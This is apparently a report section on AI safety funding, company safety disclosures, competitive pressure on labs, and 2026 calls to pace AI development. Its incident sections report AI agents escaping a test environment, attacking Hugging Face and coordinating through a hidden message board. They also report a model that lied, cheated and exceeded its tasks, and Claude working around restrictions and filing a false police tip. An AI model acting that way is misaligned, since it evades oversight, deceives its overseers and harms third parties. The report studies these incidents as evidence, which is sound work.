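In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the largest philanthropic funder in the field says it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for 13 funders as of 1 November, in millions of dollars:

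| | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | about 570 | about 1,850 |

The totals are rough. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives it to another. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because it includes a second fund that also pays for other work on catastrophic risks. Money committed in one year may also be spent over several, as with Coefficient's $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which covers three years. The field depends heavily on two people, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who supply most of Coefficient's money.

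Governments spend less on outside research. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched a grant programme, the Alignment Project, with just over £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. The programme has since grown to £27 million and made its first 60 awards. In the United States, IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI, at least $84 million a year. Coefficient recently gave $160 million, almost twice that amount, to one new alignment organization, Resolution.

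Spending on AI development is far larger. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its operating costs for the quarter were therefore about $17.6 billion. All the philanthropy expected for 2026 would cover about ten days of those costs. The filing also lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

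This comparison gives an idea of how little outside funders could do to match a developer's budget. It isn't a ratio of safety work to capability research, because Anthropic's costs include serving customers and paying its own safety teams. The gap between outside funders and Anthropic is growing, as philanthropic funding has roughly tripled in a year while Anthropic's quarterly revenue is 12 times what it was a year earlier.

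### What companies disclose

Companies probably do a large part of all safety work, but they say little about how much they do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, surveyed nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and had seven outside experts grade them. Five developers answered the survey, which asked how many technical staff worked on safety research. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI and Anthropic listed their teams without giving their sizes.

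Some organizations outside the companies do publish staff numbers. GovAI, a policy research institute, expanded its research team from 11 to 17 people in 2025 and trained a record 74 fellows for three months each, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). But a count of the field's researchers that left out the companies' own teams would miss many of them.

The Index also counts papers and other research releases that could help prevent extreme risks, leaving out capability research and work on ordinary factual errors:

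| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total rose only from 40 published safety papers in 2024 to 41 in 2025, while the industry grew enormously. It is on course for about 58 in 2026. These counts are a rough measure of safety research, because papers vary a lot in size and companies keep some of their research private. The list also changed hands in mid-2025, when the institute took over from an independent researcher. It can't show what share of the companies' published AI research is about safety, because nobody counted their other papers in the same way.

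Some AI companies give modest sums to outside researchers. According to the Future of Life Institute, a Google DeepMind fund distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year, and OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project. Anthropic pays for a fellowship and usually offers researchers $1,000 of free access to its models. The institute found no grant programme for outside safety research at the other six companies.

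The experts also graded each company's preparation for existential risks. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. In the Future of Life Institute's earlier *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the top three had all received a D. None of the nine companies has published a plan with numerical limits on the chance of losing control of its AI. The institute found no explicit strategy for controlling AGI even at the top three, which earned their higher grades through research and support for outsiders.

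These grades don't measure spending. A company could have a large safety budget without a convincing plan, perhaps because nobody knows how to write one. The institute also admits that it has trouble distinguishing a bad strategy from a secret one. Z.ai, for example, says it has an unpublished internal strategy.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI has made the only well-known promise by a leading developer to devote a specific amount of compute to safety. When it set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Many people took this to mean 20 percent of all its compute, and Quartz later described it that way. The difference is large because compute grows quickly. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, an amount equal to 20 percent in 2023 would be 1.25 percent four years later.

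In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He also said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Fortune (2024) reported in August. By then, at least eight more safety researchers had left, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Some of these staff moved elsewhere, including Leike, who later worked on Anthropic's experiments with automated safety research.

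A few days after the resignations, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received the promised compute. About six people familiar with the team told him that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that its total never came close to 20 percent. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

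Growth in OpenAI's total compute is unlikely to explain such a low figure, because the team existed for only ten months. Even if total compute doubled every six months, the pledged amount would still have been about 6 percent of it at the end of that period. OpenAI might have planned to provide most of the pledged compute in later years, but that wouldn't explain why leaders refused requests the team was already making. The sources were anonymous, but Leike had also complained publicly about a shortage of compute.

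People at OpenAI and close to it understood the pledged 20 percent to be for Superalignment. If it had covered all the company's safety work, OpenAI could have counted work it was going to do anyway, and the pledge would have been much easier to keep.

OpenAI's later promises are of money, mostly from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The foundation has committed $25 billion to two areas, curing diseases and "AI resilience", and in March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year. AI resilience includes safety research, but also defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, and work on how AI affects young people. In June the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million of resilience grants. By November it hadn't published a list of recipients, according to Manifund, so outsiders can't tell how much will go to alignment.

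In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged chips or computing time worth $250 million over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, more than the whole Alignment Project has raised so far, but the pledge doesn't show how developers divide their own compute. The company accounts that Gan used come closest to showing this, but they group safety research with all other compute that doesn't serve paying customers.

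### What counts as safety work

Changing the definition of safety spending can change the figures more than a year of growth does. Longterm Wiki (2026) records $28 million in technical safety grants in 2024 from Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy. Tests and benchmarks received 68 percent of that, and excluding them leaves about $9 million. Coefficient's own total for the year is $168 million, because it includes security and training new people, and perhaps because some grants weren't yet public.

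The share of compute that goes to safety also depends on what counts as safety. Suppose a developer uses 2 percent of its compute for alignment research, 1 percent to test for dangerous abilities, 3 percent to train its models to refuse harmful requests, and 4 percent for classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what customers ask for. The safety share is 2 percent if only alignment research counts and 10 percent if all four uses do. If the company gets twice as many customers, its classifiers will need about twice as much compute, and the broader share will rise even though the company has learned nothing new about alignment.

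Classifiers shouldn't be left out altogether, since one that stops someone from getting help with a biological weapon could prevent a catastrophe. But it wouldn't help a developer whose own AI system has hidden goals. This distinction matters for Z.ai, the only company with a published headcount. Z.ai says its safety team works on immediate product safety, such as classifiers and preventing users from getting around safeguards. The company has no papers on the Index's list.

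Interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, is hard to classify for another reason. It may help researchers detect deception, but it may also show them how to make the model more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) counts any compute that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. That rule prevents a company from relabelling its ordinary research as safety work. But it would also leave out some of the most useful safety research, and Larsen and Dean acknowledge many edge cases.

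It is similarly unclear how much security spending should count as safety spending. Stronger protection against theft can stop a reckless rival from copying a dangerous model, but it also protects the developer's profits. A developer would pay for some security even if its leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was zero.

### Whether a small share means a shortage

The share of compute that a developer spends on safety doesn't show whether its safety research is short of compute. If one developer spends 2 percent and has no useful experiments waiting, while another spends 10 percent and turns down half of its safety team's requests, the second has the shortage. Spending records also don't show how much risk another dollar would remove, which is what the right budget depends on in Jones's model.

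Safety work may be cheap. Anthropic's experiment with nine agents was, and some theoretical work needs hardly any compute. If the cost of making AI safe stays the same while spending on capability research doubles, safety's share of spending roughly halves even if all the necessary safety work still gets done. The cost is less likely to stay the same for work that has to use the newest models, because experiments cost more as models get larger.

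People may be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its own work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years but have very few advisers to find and check projects. It says a new grantmaker can expect to direct more than $30 million in the first year. Both sources were trying to recruit staff, which gave them a reason to emphasize the need, but Manifund's figures fit their claims. The 13 funders have about 140 staff working on AI safety grants, or one for every $13 million they expect to give in 2026.

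A shortage of people is still a shortage of resources. It weakens the case for a larger budget, but not the claim that safety work could come too late. It may even strengthen that claim, because a funder can approve a grant in days, while hiring takes months and training researchers takes years. Coefficient approved $10 million for a new institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation, but the institute must then recruit them.

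Small funders still turn away work that their reviewers like. In July 2026, Manifund's grantmaking.ai programme gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, although reviewers had endorsed 91. If all the winners had endorsements, 58 endorsed projects got nothing, and funding them at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost another $1.8 million. Large funders could easily afford that, so the obstacle was probably the time it takes to find and check small projects rather than a lack of money in the field. The reviewers may also have set a low standard for endorsement.

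Ordinary engineering may also improve safety as a by-product. Customers want AI agents that follow instructions and don't delete their files, so developers have a commercial reason to work on both, though they may not call this work safety research. Like other commercial incentives, this one covers only the failures that customers notice in time.

The refused requests for compute at OpenAI are better evidence of a shortage than any ratio. The Superalignment team had researchers and experiments it wanted to run, but if the reports are right, it couldn't get the chips. The refusals don't show that the experiments would have reduced the risk much. They also involved one team at one company more than two years ago, and developers have far more compute now.

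Better records could settle much of this. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and have an independent auditor check the results before publishing the totals. The totals would be most useful if they listed classifiers, security, tests and alignment research separately, so that readers could apply their own definition of safety. Companies could report their staff in the same categories.

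Audited totals would show how large the safety share is, but not whether it is too small. To judge that, an auditor would also need to know how many requests for compute a company refuses, how long safety and capability teams wait for chips, and which planned safety tests were unfinished when a model was released. A developer could also test whether safety teams need more compute by doubling it for some of them, chosen at random, for six months. If those teams solved no more problems than the others, compute probably wasn't what they lacked. Funders could publish how many proposals they rated as worth funding but rejected, and whether the reason was a lack of money, a lack of staff time or doubts about the idea.

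## Records of company decisions made under competitive pressure

OpenAI turned down its Superalignment team's requests for compute, one of several known company decisions that may have traded safety for speed. Since 2024, journalists have reported others, and companies have announced some themselves, including a few in which they gave up speed for safety. These cases show in detail what companies did, but it is harder to tell whether they would have acted differently without rivals.

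### Less time for testing

In spring 2024 OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. Three people told the Washington Post that some members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through new tests for catastrophic risks to meet a May launch date, according to a reprint in the Sun Journal. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* reports that the team had one week for the tests. OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one source said, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied that the company had cut corners. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference, so competition may well have influenced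 the date.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now routinely ran short tests. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but now got days, sometimes less than a week. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times spoke to eight people and found that the tests had also become less thorough and had fewer resources. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

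The reply is probably partly right. Software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and many later releases were updates of models that OpenAI had already tested, whereas GPT-4 was a big step up from its predecessor. But doing six months of testing in a week means working about 26 times as fast. That is plausible for a fixed list of questions, but much less so for a person looking for unknown failures, who has to notice something odd, think of a way to investigate it and try again. So the amount of safety work probably fell, though by less than the testing time did.

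A case from 2026 is the best documented because New York Times reporters saw the internal messages. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the Times story. The employees said the company added no security measures. Months after the warning, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and several other organizations.

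Better monitoring might have prevented the attack. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes for one another on a message board that the staff didn't know about. OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered most risky. This is close to what proponents of the claim fear. Employees identified the missing safety work, executives put the schedule first, and a failure of the kind the employees had worried about followed. The damage was limited, though, and the reported emails concern a release date rather than a rival.

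Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of Abundant Security, said that OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than about protecting its own systems (Yang, 2026, in the Chinese outlet DoNews). An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company takes every security concern seriously but has to improve faster.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

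Leading developers publish rules for dangerous models, and two of them mention competitors in those rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the abilities the company considers dangerous and the safeguards each one requires. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to check first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to make one only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said that its safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in the same update OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

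The reasoning behind the clause works better for some dangers than for others. If a rival's system already gives anyone instructions for a biological weapon, withholding the same instructions protects few people. But if the danger is that an AI system escapes human control, each additional system adds to it. If two systems each have an independent 10 percent chance of escaping, releasing the second raises the chance of at least one escape from 10 to 19 percent, so a rival's carelessness doesn't justify taking the same risk.

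The clause also resembles a strategy from the race models, in which a developer starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move. That strategy didn't help in Han and colleagues' short races, but in longer ones fear of retaliation might discourage a rival from dropping its safeguards. OpenAI's conditions make the clause a weak threat, but they limit how far OpenAI could lower its own safeguards.

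Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, used to be stricter. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy set capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and committed Anthropic to pausing development if the safeguards weren't ready. The original wording required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if capability advanced faster than its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

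Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." A board member defended the change for a different reason, preferring flexible responses to a rule that tied the company "to the mast".

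Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the automatic pause with regular risk reports, external reviews and a published plan for safety work. Its contents page also lists an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which was still there in version 3.4, effective July 8. According to TIME, Anthropic promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under those terms, a developer that is level with its rivals, or that can't tell who is ahead, would not have to delay. The promise fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team with a large enough lead chooses complete safety.

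Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some conclude no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. He considers competitive pressure an oversimplified explanation for the change, though not a wrong one. A company that simply wanted to avoid an expensive pause could give the same explanation. But developers rarely say openly that rivals were a reason for weakening a safety rule, and admitting it did not help Anthropic's reputation for caution.

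Anthropic published safety papers at about the same rate in early 2026 as in 2025, by the Future of Life Institute's count, so its weaker promise has not necessarily led to less safety work. The change will matter most when the company has a model that it can't yet make safe. The old policy would usually have required a pause then, but Anthropic wrote in version 2 of that policy, from October 2024, that it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent measures. The new policy leaves more to the judgment of people who are worried about falling behind.

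### Safety research with an earlier deadline

Pressure can also change which safety research a company does, even if the budget stays the same. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it would put less effort into fully explaining neural networks and more into safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

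This reason has nothing to do with rivals. Researchers often leave a problem that is going badly for one that is going well, and this team might have done so even if it had decades to work. The 18-month limit suggests, but does not establish, that the team thinks useful results are needed soon, and that would point to fast AI progress more than to competition. Even a developer with no rivals would have little use for research that needs ten years if it expected dangerous systems in two.

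If time pressure did contribute, the decision may still have been sensible, since there is no point in starting 25-year work like that in Soares's example with two years left. But if the monitors turn out to miss the most dangerous kinds of deception, developers might need a fuller understanding of models, and work towards it would have advanced less in the meantime.

### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack

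Companies also slowed down in 2026, which the simplest models of a race wouldn't predict. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On August 7 it decided that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its Preparedness Framework. It paused some work on the model and delayed the wider release, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

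OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold while staff tested the new safeguards on smaller ones. Many tests and training runs involving Astra also had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, and safety and alignment work went first. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

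It was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, according to Forlini. Other research and work on customer products continued. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack had forced the company to pause training. But the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and also pointed to Astra's abilities. The framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level, so a safety rule may have worked as intended despite the competition.

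OpenAI also published one of the few figures for the resources a precaution requires. It now uses AI to monitor its models during training and tests, which takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the work being monitored. A developer with a fixed number of chips would have to do about 17 percent less of that work to make room for the monitoring. In Gan's model, where research speed grows with the square root of compute, 30 days of research would then take about 33. Skipping the monitoring would therefore save about three days a month, which wouldn't decide most races but is enough to tempt a developer in a close one.

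A two-week pause is a small competitive loss by the same standard. Under Gan's assumption about head starts, losing half a month lowers a developer's odds against a given rival by about 4 percent. OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra in September, so whatever delay the safeguards caused probably lasted weeks. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had said that no developer could slow down alone. The pause shows that a developer can do so briefly, but OpenAI didn't have to find out whether it could stop for a year and stay competitive.

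Outsiders also have to take the company's word for why it stopped. Liu (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that some internet users wondered whether a safety pause could become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI was under commercial pressure. In the second quarter, its revenue grew to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic's revenue was above $11.5 billion. This pressure could have given OpenAI a reason to disguise a failure, but it also made a real pause more costly. The attack and the new security systems make a real pause the more likely explanation.

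### A cancelled model and tests without the internet

In late September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks during internal tests. OpenAI expected the model to be much better at working without human help, so cancelling it meant giving up a product customers would have paid for.

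The cancellation is good evidence that safety tests can stop a release even at a company that reportedly rushes them. OpenAI seems to make up for lost time by releasing models often. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. A developer that brings out a new model every month or two can drop a bad one without falling far behind. It also has a commercial reason to do so, since few customers want an agent that lies to them. The developer would have no such reason to stop a model that hid its goals and behaved well in tests.

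In October 2026, Anthropic restricted its tests rather than its releases. Its report that month, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, said that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

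In one of these incidents, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported in October. Cutting off internet access prevents such accidents immediately and costs Anthropic much less than pausing training would. But it may make the tests less realistic, because an AI agent that will have internet access when customers use it might behave differently without it. Anthropic's researchers therefore have to build convincing imitations of websites or learn less from each test.

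### Government review before release

Companies can also lose time when a government asks them to wait. On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that lets developers submit their most powerful models to the federal government up to 30 days before release. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), the review is voluntary but otherwise closely resembles a mandatory Biden administration requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order mainly as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the United States ahead in AI.

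In early August, officials met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies and produced a new voluntary framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government displeased smaller developers by not publishing the framework.

A delay that applies to every developer, like the common rule in Gan's model, doesn't change anyone's place in the race. A voluntary review gives only part of this benefit, since a developer that skips it could release its model up to a month sooner. Even a mandatory review would delay only the release, and the developer could keep training its next model in the meantime. The review might therefore protect the public better without giving safety researchers much more time before the next advance in capability.

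### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

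- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

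The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord mentions that laws or regulations might follow, but it creates no legal requirements and sets no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei said the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

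The four layers might have helped with the warnings at OpenAI. Employees told the New York Times that Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the company's everyday security decisions, according to Yang. If the accord had been in force and OpenAI had followed it, an internal team, an outside auditor and board members could each have asked why the company wasn't monitoring all its tests. The accord wouldn't have given them the power to postpone the release, but a board committee could have effectively delayed it by insisting that the company fix the problem first.

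The accord does much less about the race itself. It sets no minimum time for testing, no minimum share of resources for safety, and no limit on how fast a company may develop AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, rivals can sometimes hold one another to a safe pace if each quickly sees when another speeds up. The accord's auditors report to the board of the company they audit and examine its controls rather than its speed, so rivals would learn little from them. No Chinese developer signed, and a company that ignores the accord risks only its reputation.

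The accord could still make later rules easier to introduce. A government that wanted to limit the speed of development would need people inside each company who understand its training runs and can report on them honestly, and the accord could provide some of those people. It might also delay such rules if politicians decide that the companies already have the problem under control.

### Who reveals what

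Nearly all the reports of rushed testing concern OpenAI. The company may rush more than others, but it also has many critical former employees and gets a lot of press attention. A developer whose staff never speak to reporters could run shorter tests without outsiders knowing. xAI and DeepSeek had published no safety papers by the Future of Life Institute's count, so the lack of leaks about their testing isn't reassuring.

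People who think a test was too short have more reason to call a reporter than people who think it was long enough. Companies have the opposite bias, since they would rather announce a pause than a skipped test. Counting the known cases on each side therefore can't show how often companies choose speed over safety.

It would also help to know what OpenAI would have done without Google and Anthropic. It might still have had launch dates, impatient investors and executives who thought the danger was small. Drug reviewers at the FDA have no rival, and their approvals still cluster just before deadlines. A better comparison would check whether companies spent less time testing models they released soon after a rival's new model than testing their other models. For this, companies would have to publish when they started and finished testing each model, which would reveal few technical secrets.

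The evidence that competition affected company decisions is therefore stronger for safety rules than for testing. OpenAI included a provision about rivals in its framework, and Anthropic named competition as a reason for giving up its pause commitment. In the testing cases, the direct evidence shows pressure to meet a deadline, and it is a reasonable guess that rivals contributed to that pressure.

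In 2026, the companies showed restraint after they had seen a problem. OpenAI paused after its models attacked another company and Astra showed dangerous abilities, and it cancelled a model that had misbehaved in tests. Anthropic changed its tests after Claude had interfered with real websites. This supports Dai's view that leaders hold back when they can see an unsolved problem. If he is right, competition does the most harm to work on problems that haven't yet caused an incident. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this harm, because a company can drop such work without breaking a published rule or shortening a test.

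## Surveys, forecasts and statements from those who build AI

In the summer and autumn of 2026, many of the people who build AI said publicly that they might not have enough time to make it safe. They see unreleased models and internal tests, so they may know more than outsiders about how much time is left. But their companies have a large stake in how governments respond, and knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its progress.

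### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July claim that leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI may then improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it. They think industry, governments and society may therefore need the option to buy time. They admit that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together.

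Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. They are asking for the ability to slow down, not for a pause. The request can be signed by people who want to stop immediately and by people who doubt that a slowdown will ever be necessary but want the option. A signature is therefore weak evidence of how much time the signatory thinks is left.

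More than 1,200 people had signed by July 30, and 1,386 by September 19. They include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Some added comments. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing "works only if it is done internationally" and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate. His reason makes sense in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where a firm may be willing to hold back only if it believes its rival is willing too.

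The count can't show what share of AI developers agree, because nobody recorded how many people saw the statement and decided not to sign. Signing probably wasn't very risky for developers' careers. Amodei had signed, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, Axios reported.

### Amodei's first essay

On June 4, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, the first leading developer to do so explicitly, according to Axios. In July, Altman said he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development. On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers should start slowing down now.

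He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task in the July incident. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

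METR's later findings support the first reason for Amodei's own company, but the evidence that the whole industry has accelerated is weaker.

Amodei thinks the slowdown some people were asking for in 2023 made little sense. The models of the time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. He compares it to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models are much more informative, and he believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, an extra month is more useful now than it was three years ago. Bostrom uses the same reasoning to argue for a late pause.

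Amodei's plan has three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei thinks governments could most easily agree to ban obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thinks it would be harder to agree to test models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself.

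Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman acknowledged the change would have downsides. He also said that OpenAI didn't have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety.

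### A few months or many years

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The fifth element is pacing the frontier itself, and Amodei favours letting the government block models whose safety measures have not kept up with their capabilities.

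Anthropic voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for capability research. It had also delayed pretraining its next model, when a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

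Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes the right choices can make the risks "very small".

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He welcomed the essay but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping on safety research. Because the US lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown might be enough, though Amodei doesn't say so directly. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement with China. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as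 the US could without losing.

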